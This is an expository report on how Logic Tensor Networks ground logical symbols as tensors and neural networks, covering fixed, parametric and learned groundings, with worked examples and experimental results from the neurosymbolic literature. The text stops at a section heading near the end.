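# Grounding logical symbols in neural networks: fixed, parametric and learned groundings

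## Symbols, interpretations and groundings

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic logic, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. A neural network operates on arrays of numbers, while a logical rule is a string of symbols, so a system that uses both needs a way to translate between them. The Logic Tensor Networks framework (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) does this by giving every symbol a numerical meaning. A name such as "Alice" stands for a list of numbers. A property such as "pedestrian" stands for a function, often a neural network, that takes a list of numbers and returns a single number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this assignment of meanings to symbols a *grounding* and write it $G$.

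Once a trained network has a name in a logical language, such as *Pedestrian*, people can use it in rules, query it and test what the rules imply about it. Determining whether the network actually responds to pedestrians is a separate, harder problem.

### The vocabulary of first-order logic

The standard account of the framework is a later and longer paper, also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020). *Constants* name particular objects, which in one of the paper's examples are the people Alice, Bob and Charlie and the towns Rome and Seoul. *Variables* such as $x$ and $u$ stand for an unspecified person or town. A *function* symbol forms a new name from existing ones. For instance, if we add the symbol birthplace to the example, birthplace(Alice) denotes a town. Constants, variables and the expressions built from them with functions are called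 *terms*.

A *predicate* applied to terms forms an *atomic formula*, or atom, such as lives_in(Alice, Rome), which can be true or false. *Connectives* join atoms into longer formulas: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). The *quantifiers* are ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists), as in ∀x ∃u lives_in(x, u), "everyone lives in some town". This formula is *closed* because each of its variables has a quantifier. In lives_in(x, Rome), the variable $x$ is *free*, and the formula has no single truth value until $x$ is assigned a value.

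The list of symbols a language may use is its *signature*. In Badreddine and colleagues' version, the signature also has types, which they call domains. The predicate lives_in takes a person and then a town, so lives_in(Bob, Charlie) is ill-formed rather than false.

### The link that classical logic leaves out

In classical logic, an *interpretation* connects symbols such as "Rome" with the things they stand for. It picks a set of objects, called the domain, matches each constant with one of them, and fixes which pairs of objects stand in the relation lives_in. Logicians use the interpretation to describe the language, but a program that reasons in the language doesn't need it. Given the fact lives_in(Alice, Rome) and the rule that whoever lives in Rome pays tax there, a theorem prover will derive that Alice pays tax in Rome. The derivation works the same way if "lives_in" is replaced with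 "R17" throughout. Badreddine and colleagues point out that ordinary knowledge bases leave the link between symbols and domain implicit because it has no effect on the computation.

A valid proof stays valid whatever its symbols stand for, which is useful for deduction but becomes a problem when the input is a photograph. A rule about pedestrians cannot be applied to an array of pixels until something has determined whether the pixels show a pedestrian.

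### The grounding function

Real Logic, the language of Logic Tensor Networks, makes the link between symbols and their meanings part of the knowledge base. It replaces the abstract interpretation with an explicit function $G$ into *tensors*, which are arrays of real numbers with any number of axes. Single numbers, vectors and matrices are all tensors, as is a colour image of 256 × 256 × 3 values.

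The definition has two steps. First, $G$ maps each domain to a set of tensors, the admissible values for objects of that type. A domain of colour images might get a subset of $\mathbb{R}^{256\times256\times3}$. Then $G$ maps the symbols themselves:

- a constant to one tensor from the set for its domain;
- a variable to a finite sequence of such tensors, $\langle d_1, \dots, d_k\rangle$;
- a function symbol to a function from tensors to tensors;
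- a predicate symbol to a function from tensors to the interval [0, 1].

Longer expressions get their values from the values of their parts. The value of $p(t)$ is the function for $p$ applied to the tensor for $t$, written $G(p(t)) = G(p)(G(t))$. This value is a *truth degree*, which Badreddine and colleagues interpret as the system's confidence that the formula is true. Connectives and quantifiers correspond to numerical operations that combine truth degrees into new ones.

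Serafini and d'Avila Garcez give an example with three short documents. The constant $o_1$ names the text "John studies logic and plays football", and $G(o_1)$ is its vector of word counts over a nine-word dictionary. The function symbol concat, which joins two documents, is grounded as vector addition. The predicate Sim, for similarity, is grounded as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which cannot fall below 0 here because word counts are never negative. The similarity between the first two documents joined together and the third is the cosine between the sum of the first two vectors and the third vector, which is 13/14.83, or about 0.88. Computing it takes only arithmetic and doesn't depend on a reader knowing what "similar" means.

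A variable in Real Logic holds a whole sequence of values at once, whereas a textbook variable takes one value at a time. The same value may occur twice in the sequence, as the same row may occur twice in a dataset. A quantifier ranges only over that sequence, so during training "for every image" means every image in the current batch.

A term or atom with free variables therefore has many values, and $G$ arranges them in a tensor with one axis per variable. Badreddine and colleagues illustrate this with a variable $x$ of three positive numbers and a variable $y$ of two negative ones. The function $f$ multiplies its two arguments. The predicate $p$ adds its arguments and squashes the sum into [0, 1] with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Putting in $x = \langle 1, 2, 3\rangle$ and $y = \langle -1, -2\rangle$ gives

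$$G(f(x,y)) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -4 \\ -3 & -6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G(p(x, f(x,y))) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.27 \\ 0.50 & 0.12 \\ 0.50 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows correspond to values of $x$ and columns to values of $y$. The bottom right entry of the second matrix is the truth degree of $p(x, f(x,y))$ when $x$ is 3 and $y$ is −2. The product is −6, the sum is −3, and the logistic function maps −3 to about 0.05. Although $x$ occurs twice in the formula, it adds only one axis because both occurrences refer to the same individual, and a constant adds no axis. If $f$ returned vectors of length $m$, its tensor would be 3 × 2 × $m$, but a predicate always returns a single number for each combination of values.

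A quantifier removes the axis of the variable it binds. Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024), in *LTNtorch*, evaluate the formula ∀x ∃y (P(x, y) ∧ Q(y)) on the same 3-by-2 arrangement. First ∃y reduces the six truth degrees to three, one for each value of $x$, and then ∀x reduces those three to one.

### Two other meanings of "grounding"

In logic, "grounding" has an older and more common meaning, which is replacing a formula's variables with constants. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the word this way. For example, substituting Italy for $x$ and Europe for $y$ in LocIn(x, y), "x is located in y", produces the ground formula LocIn(Italy, Europe). Doing this for every possible substitution is called *full grounding*, and the computation it requires grows quickly. One of the paper's datasets has 272 entities, so a single rule with three variables has 272³, or about 20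 million, instances. The paper lists Logic Tensor Networks among the methods that use full grounding, which refers to how many instances of a rule they consider and is unrelated to $G$. To avoid confusion, both papers titled *Logic Tensor Networks* call the replacement of variables *instantiation*, as this report does from here on.

The remaining use comes from cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols of a formal system could have a meaning that belongs to the system and is not just borrowed from the people who read its output. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. A person who already knows another language might manage it, as cryptologists decode ancient scripts. A person with no first language could not, in Harnad's view, and a purely symbolic program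 is in roughly that position.

People often treat Harnad's symbol grounding problem as a version of John Searle's Chinese Room, the 1980 argument that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding any. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes the two. Searle targeted neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad targeted only symbolic AI and thought the problem had a solution. Harnad proposed a hybrid system in which elementary symbols name categories such as "horse", and learned feature detectors pick out the members of each category from sensory input. Harnad suggested neural networks as the natural mechanism for learning the detectors. A predicate horse(x) computed by an image classifier looks much like this pairing of symbol and detector.

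Badreddine and colleagues say only that their task is "akin to" Harnad's problem, and the caution seems right. The grounding $G$ gives each symbol a definite numerical role, but a person chose the vector for Alice and decided to call one output of a network "horse". More recent neurosymbolic work uses Harnad's phrase for a narrower problem. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), the problem is how to connect perceptual data with abstract concepts so that a symbol tracks the things its name refers to. With enough labelled pictures, one can in principle test whether the output named "red light" is high when there is a red light, but no such test would show that the symbol's meaning is intrinsic in Harnad's sense.

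### Fixed, parametric and learned groundings

The meaning of some symbols is known before training, as it was for every symbol in the document example. A *fixed grounding* is specified in advance and does not change during training.

For other symbols, nobody can write the function down. For example, no one has a formula that takes pixels and returns the degree to which they show a horse. But one can choose a form for the function and leave some of its numbers open as parameters. This gives a *parametric grounding*, which Badreddine and colleagues write $G(\cdot \mid \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. In a simple case, they ground a function symbol $f$ as a linear map, $v \mapsto A_f v + b_f$, whose parameters are the entries of the matrix $A_f$ and the vector $b_f$. For a predicate, the form is usually a neural network and the parameters are its weights. Constants can have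 parameters as well. The 2016 paper's experiment on smoking and friendship among 14 people had no measurements of the people, so training had to find a vector for each of them.

The *hypothesis space* $\Theta$ is the set of all values the parameters may take. Training searches $\Theta$ for values that make the formulas of the knowledge base as true as possible. A *learned grounding* is the parametric grounding with the values that training finds.

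A learned grounding is a parametric grounding after training. Training changes only the stored numbers, while the symbol, the rules and the form of the function stay the same. An untrained network already works as a predicate, because its starting weights, usually random, are enough for it to return a truth degree for any input of the right shape. In the simplest experiment that Badreddine and colleagues report, a network learns to tell the points near the centre of a square from the rest. Its accuracy averaged 0.5 at the start, no better than chance, and rose quickly over the first few passes through the data. The predicate had a grounding throughout, so the fact that a formula has a truth degree is no evidence that its predicates mean anything sensible yet.

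Badreddine and colleagues define a theory as the triple $\langle K, G(\cdot \mid \theta), \Theta\rangle$ of formulas, parametric grounding and hypothesis space. A theory with particular learned values of $\theta$ is a *grounded theory*. In the 2016 paper, the same phrase means nearly the opposite, a set of formulas with a grounding for only some of the symbols, which learning has yet to extend to the others.

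### A running example: adding handwritten digits

One task that recurs throughout this literature illustrates all of these pieces. It comes from the work on DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic system that uses probabilistic logic, and Badreddine and colleagues restate it in Real Logic. The data are pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each pair is labeled with the sum of its two digits, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 have the label 11. The system does not see labels for the individual images during training.

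| Symbol | Kind | Numerical meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| img₁, img₂, … | constants | 28 × 28 grey values between 0 and 1 | fixed |
| 0, 1, 2, … | constants | the numbers themselves | fixed |
| + | function | ordinary addition | fixed |
| = | predicate | 1 if the two numbers are equal, otherwise 0 | fixed |
| digit | predicate | a neural network with ten outputs | parametric, then learned |

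The variables $x$ and $y$ hold the first and second images of the pairs, and $n$ holds the sums. The atom digit(x, d) is supposed to mean that image $x$ shows the digit $d$. To evaluate it, the network takes the image and outputs ten numbers that add up to 1, and $d$ selects one of them. A single rule connects this predicate with the data: for every pair of images with its sum $n$, there are digits $d_1$ and $d_2$ with $d_1 + d_2 = n$ such that digit(x, $d_1$) and digit(y, $d_2$) both hold. When $n$ is 3, the candidates are (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and any of them can satisfy the rule. The name "digit" has no effect on training, and the network learns what to recognise from the sums and the arithmetic.

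Badreddine and colleagues train on batches of 32 image pairs, so under the axis rule digit(x, d) is a table of 32 × 10 truth degrees. A literal reading of "for every $x$, $y$ and $n$" would produce 32³ combinations, most of them pairing images with a sum from a different example. Real Logic's special quantifier, Diag, matches the sequences item by item and keeps only the 32 triples that occur in the data.

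### From the 2016 paper to current libraries

The first version of the framework had no types. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez mapped every constant, whether a person or a town, to a vector of the same length $n$, so lives_in(Bob, Charlie) would have been a well-formed formula. Badreddine and colleagues added typed domains, Diag, and a way to restrict a quantifier to objects that meet a condition. Digit addition needs both Diag and this restriction, which keeps only digits with the right sum. Their paper first appeared in 2020, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2022.

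The software moved from TensorFlow 1 to TensorFlow 2 with that paper, and then to PyTorch with the LTNtorch library that Carraro and colleagues describe. The definition of $G$ has barely changed, and *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the approach to football video, still maps a constant to a vector and a variable to a batch of vectors, although the vectors now come from systems that detect and track the players.

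The larger changes concern data with internal order. In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) add named axes for things like time steps, so that a variable can hold, for example, 32 videos of 8 frames each and a rule can refer to consecutive frames. Without these axes, their semantics reduces to the original one. Their library also separates symbols from their meanings. The user first declares the symbols and their types in a Signature, and the library can then check whether a formula is well formed. After that, the user creates an Interpretation and attaches a tensor, an ordinary function or a neural network to each name.

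## Fixing the symbols whose meaning is known

In the digit-addition task, every symbol except *digit* has a fixed grounding. Some symbols cannot be fixed so completely, because the designer knows only the range in which a value must lie or because the only available definition is a network someone else has trained.

### Bounds, features and labels

At minimum, a designer can bound a domain. In examples from Badreddine and colleagues, colours must be triplets of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and the function age(x) must return an integer from 0 to 100. A bound leaves the exact value open, but other symbols may depend on the bound. Cosine similarity, for example, can be as low as −1 for vectors with negative entries, so on such a domain it would need rescaling to serve as a predicate.

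Supplying a constant's features fixes it completely. In the Iris dataset, a standard collection for testing classifiers, each flower is a vector of four measurements: the length and width of its sepals and petals. The names of the three species have no measurements, so Badreddine and colleagues give each name a *one-hot* vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. These vectors are all equally far apart, whereas numbering the species 1, 2 and 3 would put the first closer to the second than to the third, a difference with no botanical meaning.

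A one-hot vector also works as a selector. The predicate P(x, l), "flower x belongs to species l", has the grounding

$$G(P \mid \theta)(x, l) = l^{\top} \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}_\theta(x)),$$

where MLP is a small neural network with three outputs and softmax rescales the outputs so that they are positive and add up to 1. If the result is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $l$ is [0, 1, 0], the product picks out 0.2. The network is still open to training, but the softmax around it is fixed, and it makes the species compete. Two of them can never both score above 0.5, so the knowledge base needs no rule to exclude double membership.

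Badreddine and colleagues handle a dataset of crabs differently. Each crab is blue or orange and also male or female, so two of the four labels should be high at once, and a single softmax over all four would be wrong. They let each output vary freely between 0 and 1 and add two rules: no crab is both blue and orange, and no crab is both male and female. The network can still output 0.6 for both blue and orange. If "and" is multiplication and "not" is subtraction from 1, the first rule's truth degree for that crab is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and training adjusts the network to raise it. The same kind of knowledge can therefore be built into a fixed part of the grounding, where it always holds, or written as a rule that holds only to the degree that training achieves.

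For functions, the obvious candidates are the operations of arithmetic. The digits in the addition task have to be integers, because one-hot vectors don't add up to anything useful, and the predicate *digit* converts them to one-hot vectors internally. In a harder version, the images form two-digit numbers, and the fixed part of the rule is $10d_1 + d_2 + 10d_3 + d_4 = n$. Badreddine and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that had to choose among the 199 possible sums without any arithmetic. With 15,000 training examples, the Logic Tensor Network got 95.4% of the sums right and the ordinary network 47.2%. With 1,500 examples, the figures were 88.2% and 2.1%. (These are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs for each method, since about one run in five of the neurosymbolic system got stuck at the start.)

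Fixing the sum $n$ matters as much as fixing the addition. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant with three images that requires only that the predicted digits of the first two add up to the predicted digit of the third. A network can satisfy this perfectly by classifying every image as 0. In the original task, that solution fails on a pair labelled 11, because 11 is a constant that training cannot change.

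### How close counts as equal

Exact equality is enough for the addition task, where it only selects which pairs of digits the rule considers, but it causes difficulty when a learned function must match a target value. Badreddine and colleagues train a function $f^*$ to predict house prices per unit area from six features, such as the age of the house and the distance to the nearest station, using 414 examples. The rule requires $f^*(x)$ to equal the recorded price $y$ for every house. With exact equality, predictions that are off by 1 and by 1,000 both score 0, and a small improvement to either leaves the score at 0. Gradient training relies on small changes in the score, so it could not improve the function.

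They therefore fix a predicate eq by a formula, called *smooth equality*:

$$G(\mathrm{eq})(u, v) = \exp(-\alpha \cdot d(u, v)),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two values and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. Identical values score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The experiment used $\alpha = 0.05$, for which a gap of 1 gives $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$ and a gap of 10 gives $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. Other choices give a very different predicate:

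| Gap between the values | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

If every prediction is off by exactly 10, the rule "predicted and recorded prices are equal" has a truth degree of 0.95, 0.61 or 0.007, depending on the column. Saying that the rule is 95% satisfied therefore means very little without α and the unit of the prices. Quoting prices in a unit ten times smaller multiplies every gap by 10, which has the same effect as multiplying α by 10.

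The choice of α also affects learning. The slope of the score with respect to the gap has size $\alpha e^{-\alpha d}$, which scales each house's contribution to the gradient. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 0.030 for α = 0.05 but only 0.003 for α = 0.5. A large α therefore produces strong updates for near misses and very weak ones for predictions that are far off, which are usually the ones that need correcting early in training. For a given gap $d$, the slope is largest when $\alpha = 1/d$. Badreddine and colleagues mention an alternative, $1/(1 + \alpha d)$, for cases where the exponential falls too quickly. At α = 0.05 and a gap of 100, it still gives 0.17, compared with 0.007 for the exponential.

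Smooth equality keeps some properties of ordinary equality. Everything equals itself to degree 1, and the order of the arguments makes no difference. Transitivity holds only in a weakened form. By the triangle inequality, the degree to which a equals c is at least the product of the degrees to which a equals b and b equals c. With α = 0.05, prices of 20 and 30 are equal to degree 0.61, as are 30 and 40, but 20 and 40 are equal only to degree 0.37, which is exactly the product before rounding. Converting the degrees to yes or no at 0.5 breaks transitivity, because 20 then equals 30 and 30 equals 40, but 20 does not equal 40. Arguments that chain equalities should therefore use the degrees themselves.

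### Image regions as fixed vectors

Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017) ran an early test of fixed features on photographs in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*. The system had to identify the object in each *bounding box*, a rectangular region of the image, and determine whether that object was part of the object in another box, as a tail is part of a cat.

Each box is a constant. Its vector contains the scores that Fast R-CNN, an existing object detector, gives the box for every object type, followed by the coordinates of two opposite corners. These vectors stay fixed, and the system uses them to learn one predicate per object type and a two-place predicate, partOf.

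Donadello and colleagues also wrote down explicit formulas for the same predicates, as a baseline. A box is a cat if "cat" has the highest detector score. For partOf, they start from the inclusion ratio, the share of box $b$ that lies inside box $b'$:

$$ir(b, b') = \frac{\mathrm{area}(b \cap b')}{\mathrm{area}(b)}.$$

A cat asleep on a sofa may have an inclusion ratio of 1 even though it is not part of the sofa. So the formula multiplies the ratio by the detector scores of the two types, counting only pairs in which the first type can be a part of the second. It returns 1 if the result reaches a threshold.

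The data came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of 10,103 photographs with labelled objects and parts. After merging fine-grained labels such as "left lower leg" and "left upper leg", the researchers had 20 types of whole object and 39 types of part. They trained one network on the labels alone and another on the labels plus rules about parts and wholes, such as that nothing is part of its own part, that a cat is not part of anything else, and that a tail has no parts.

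They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. *Precision* is the share of positive answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds. For indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.800 on object types, compared with 0.756 for Fast R-CNN alone. On partOf, it scored 0.598, compared with 0.172 for the formula. It also beat the network without rules on both tasks. But Fast R-CNN classified animals and vehicles better than the network with rules, by 0.05 for animals and 0.037 for vehicles.

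With half of the training data for indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.767 on object types and 0.623 on partOf. The partOf score is higher than with all the data, so differences of two or three hundredths are probably noise. The lead of 0.044 over Fast R-CNN is not much larger than that, but the lead on partOf is far too large to be noise. In *Real Logic and Logic Tensor Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Jónsson (2018) repeated the experiments and confirmed the original results, but only after some changes to the model, and found the performance "somewhat unstable". Jónsson had expected additional rules to make the results vary less between runs, but they varied more.

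Donadello and colleagues then damaged the training labels by giving 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the boxes a random wrong type and flipping the partOf label for the same share of pairs. Both networks got worse as the noise increased, but the one with rules got worse more slowly, and the gap between them grew. One would expect this if the rules supply information that the damaged labels no longer carry.

The score of 0.172 shows that an explicit formula can be easy to understand and still be a poor substitute for parthood. Suppose a tail lies entirely inside the box of its cat and the detector gives each the right type with a score of 0.8. The product is 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.7 the formula does not count the tail as part of the cat.

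The fixed vectors also limit what the system can learn. A predicate is a function of the vector alone, so it must give two boxes with the same vector the same truth degree. The detector's scores and four coordinates contain no direct information about fur colour, for example. Neither training nor extra rules could teach the system a predicate *striped* unless stripes happened to affect the scores. Jónsson makes the general point that the chosen representation limits every prediction the system can make.

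### Frozen networks as predicates

In the PASCAL-Part experiment, the pretrained detector only supplied features, and the learned predicates could override its output. A pretrained network can also serve as the predicate itself. For example, a network with frozen weights can classify whether an image shows a pedestrian, and its output, converted to a number between 0 and 1, is the truth degree. During training, this works as a fixed grounding, like cosine similarity, although its meaning can't be read from a formula.

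The networks people use for this are *foundation models*, which are trained on very large and varied datasets. Most are *vision-language models*, which accept both images and text. With these models, unlike the network for *digit*, the symbol's name matters. The word "pedestrian" is part of the input, so what the model learned about that word in pretraining influences what the predicate computes.

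Several systems from 2025 work this way. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) does not fine-tune its vision-language model, because fine-tuning a large one is extremely expensive. *NePTune* (2025) draws boxes around objects in the image and uses the model to score each property or relation. The reasoning step therefore receives degrees of truth, whereas some earlier systems used fixed vision tools that return only discrete labels. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), the model handles perception and a program combines its outputs. On one visual puzzle, the model alone produced a complicated rule and missed a simple one about round shapes, which it found when it only had to handle perception.

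Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that prompting should largely replace the training of perception networks. They kept the symbolic program for each of five standard tasks and compared prompted models with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train their own networks. The figures are for final answers:

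| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic formula | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family relations in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Questions about coloured solids | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

These numbers understate how well the models recognise single concepts, because one mistake can spoil an answer. If errors on the five digits are independent and never cancel out, a model that gets 86% of sums right reads about 97% of individual digits correctly, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. The prompted models were also less sensitive to changes in the images. A small amount of random noise lowered the trained system's score on the formula task by 21 percentage points and the prompted system's by 6.

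The leaf task is the most instructive failure. Its program is a decision tree from a plant database, which identifies a species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues found that these properties are often very hard to see in the photographs. They took leaves that Scallop classified correctly and the prompted model did not, and asked ten people about Scallop's intermediate answers. These people rejected 59% of its answers about margins and 60% of those about shapes. On texture, they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. So part of Scallop's advantage came from learning intermediate values that led the tree to the right species, whether or not they matched the leaf's appearance. The prompted model was frozen and could not adapt to the tree, so its errors showed a mismatch between the rules and the pictures.

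### Measured accuracy of the concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "red bill", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Annotating every concept by hand is expensive, so "label-free" versions get the labels from a vision-language model. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with labels from human annotators. This comparison gives more direct evidence about a predicate than final answers do.

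They tested three such models on simple computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts (Shapes3d), celebrity faces with 39 (CelebA) and birds with 112 (CUB). Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts:

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
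| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The simplest images produced the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too unlike the pretraining images, and doubt that the models have trouble with colours and shapes as such. The result limits one of the main advantages of a frozen predicate. Because its weights never change, one can measure its error rate once and rely on the figure through any number of training runs, which is impossible if training keeps changing the predicate. But the figure holds only for the kind of image tested. Grounding DINO, for example, scored 0.97 on birds but 0.18 on Shapes3d.

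LLaVA's score on birds is also hard to interpret because the prompt gave the class of the image, which for birds is the species, before asking about the concept. A correct "yes" to a question about the bill may therefore reflect general knowledge of the species rather than the picture. Such a prompt can produce training labels, but it can't serve as a predicate for new images, because their species isn't known yet.

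All three were modest models even in 2025. Debole and colleagues thought larger ones might label better but left them out because of the cost. In Stein and colleagues' experiments, the gap to trained systems generally narrowed as models grew. The table covers only these models and images, and current models may well do much better. It does show that the labels need checking, because the final accuracy can hide wrong labels. One label-free classifier that learned its concepts from CLIP reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96 on the Shapes3d task, even though CLIP's concept labels there were mostly wrong.

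Some label-free bottlenecks apply the frozen CLIP model's scores directly to each new image, which is a fully fixed grounding. Others use the frozen model only to label training images, then train a separate concept extractor to imitate those labels. The extractor is a learned grounding with a frozen teacher, and Marra and colleagues note that it may inherit the teacher's semantic mismatches along with its useful knowledge.

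Some systems also ask a language model which concepts to include. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice" in published concept lists for classifying photographs of birds. The first is a property of diamonds and the second can't be seen in a photograph, but a vision-language model will still return a number for both.

Supplying inaccurate values can also be worse than supplying none. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests concept bottleneck models on synthetic data, one model classified robots with 84.5% accuracy. Replacing all of its uncertain concept values with correct ones raised accuracy to 92.0%, but using values from a language model instead lowered it to 83.6%.

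Training with rules cannot correct a frozen predicate, and it can spread that predicate's errors to the symbols still being learned. Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. The pedestrian predicate is frozen and the red-light predicate is learned. If the pedestrian predicate misses pedestrians at night, some night-time images will have the label "stop", no red light and a pedestrian score near 0. Training can satisfy the rule on these images only by raising the red-light score, so the red-light predicate will learn to detect red lights that aren't there.

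## Choosing a parametric form for the symbols to be learned

The red-light predicate in that example could fit the pedestrian predicate's errors because its parametric form was flexible enough. The designer has to choose a parametric form for every symbol to be learned because, as Serafini and d'Avila Garcez point out, nobody can in practice search through all possible groundings, so the search has to stay within one class of functions.

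The choice of parametric form also makes some formulas mostly true, and prevents others from being fully true, whatever values the parameters take. This happens even though these formulas are not axioms in the knowledge base.

### Constants as trainable vectors

An *embedding* is a vector whose entries are parameters. In the smoking and friendship example, Badreddine and colleagues represent each of the 14 people by a vector that starts as five random numbers, and three small networks compute *smokes*, *friends* and *cancer* from these vectors. They kept the networks small so that most of the learning would happen in the vectors, although the networks have 427 parameters in total and the vectors only 70.

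Training can change embeddings to suit the predicates, whereas the vectors of the image regions are fixed. For example, it can move two people's vectors apart whenever the formulas distinguish between them. But the embeddings contain only information that comes from the formulas. A trained *digit* predicate works on a new image immediately, while a fifteenth person has no vector until someone adds facts about that person and trains again.

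### Functions as linear maps or regression networks

In the 2016 version, a function symbol $f$ with $m$ arguments, each a vector of length $n$, has the form

$$G(f)(v_1, \dots, v_m) = M_f\, v + N_f,$$

where $v$ is the list of all $mn$ input numbers placed end to end, $M_f$ is an $n \times mn$ matrix and $N_f$ is a vector of length $n$. Joining two documents by adding their word counts is the special case in which $M_f$ consists of two identity matrices side by side and $N_f$ is zero. Multiplying two arguments together is beyond any map of this kind.

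Requiring functions to be linear affects even formulas that contain no function symbol. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez replace each "there exists" with a new function, a standard step called skolemisation. "Everyone has a friend", ∀x ∃y F(x, y), becomes ∀x F(x, f(x)), where f picks out a friend for each person. If f has to be linear, the formula becomes stronger, because a single linear rule must turn every person's vector into a friend's vector. The output also need not match the vector of any of the 14 people, so the "friend" may not correspond to a person. The later version avoids both problems by letting ∃ range over the listed people.

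For house prices, Badreddine and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of eight units and a single output with no squashing function, so the output can be any real number. The network has 137 parameters. A linear map from the six features would need only seven, but each extra year of age would then change the price by the same amount, however close the house is to a station.

### Predicates as networks

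The 2016 paper grounds every predicate as a *neural tensor network*:

$$G(P)(v) = \sigma\left(u_P^{\top} \tanh\left(v^{\top} W_P^{[1:k]} v + V_P\, v + B_P\right)\right).$$

Here $v$ again holds the arguments end to end. The designer chooses $k$, and training finds the rest:

- $W_P$ is a stack of $k$ square matrices of size $mn \times mn$. Each matrix $W_i$ yields one number, $v^{\top} W_i v$, which is a weighted sum of products of two entries of $v$.
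- $V_P$ is a $k \times mn$ matrix that adds $k$ weighted sums of single entries.
- $B_P$ is a list of $k$ offsets.
- $u_P$ is a list of $k$ weights. After tanh has squeezed each of the $k$ results into the range from −1 to 1, these weights combine them into one number, and the logistic function σ turns that number into a truth degree.

The products let the predicate compare its arguments. Suppose each person is a single number and $k$ is 1. Let $W$ have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and let $V = 0$, $B = 1$ and $u = 4$. Then $v^{\top} W v = -(x - y)^2$, so the predicate measures how close the two numbers are. Two people with the same number are friends to degree σ(4 tanh 1) ≈ 0.95, and people at 0 and 2 are friends to degree σ(4 tanh(−3)) ≈ 0.02. The predicate is also symmetric with these weights. A designer who allowed only weights that make the predicate symmetric would no longer need the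 rule "if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x".

The tanh also limits the truth values. With $u = 4$, the degree to which two people are friends lies between 0.018 and 0.982, whatever their vectors.

The matrices grow with the square of the input length. One matrix has 100 entries for two people described by five numbers each, and 614,656 for a single 28 × 28 image. Later work therefore uses other networks. For short lists of measurements, Badreddine and colleagues use a *multilayer perceptron*, a chain of linear maps with a fixed curve applied after each hidden layer. For digits they use a *convolutional network*, which slides small filters across the image. Reusing the filters this way assumes that a stroke is the same wherever it appears. The first layer has six filters of 5 × 5 pixels and only 156 parameters.

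The number of outputs also matters. Carraro and colleagues separate dogs from cats with one predicate, *Dog*, computed by a convolutional network with a single output. They don't define a predicate *Cat*, so ¬Dog should be true for images of cats. Reading ¬Dog as "cat" works only if every image shows one or the other.

The game-playing system in *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) cuts the image of a 5 × 5 board into 25 patches and passes each one through a network with five outputs: empty, agent, circle, cross and square. Amador and Gierasimczuk call the choice of 25 patches and five outputs "soft knowledge injection" and reserve "actual" knowledge injection for the axioms. The soft kind is quite a strong constraint here, because the network receives one patch at a time and no amount of training can make a cell's label depend on its neighbours.

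### One predicate per class or one for all

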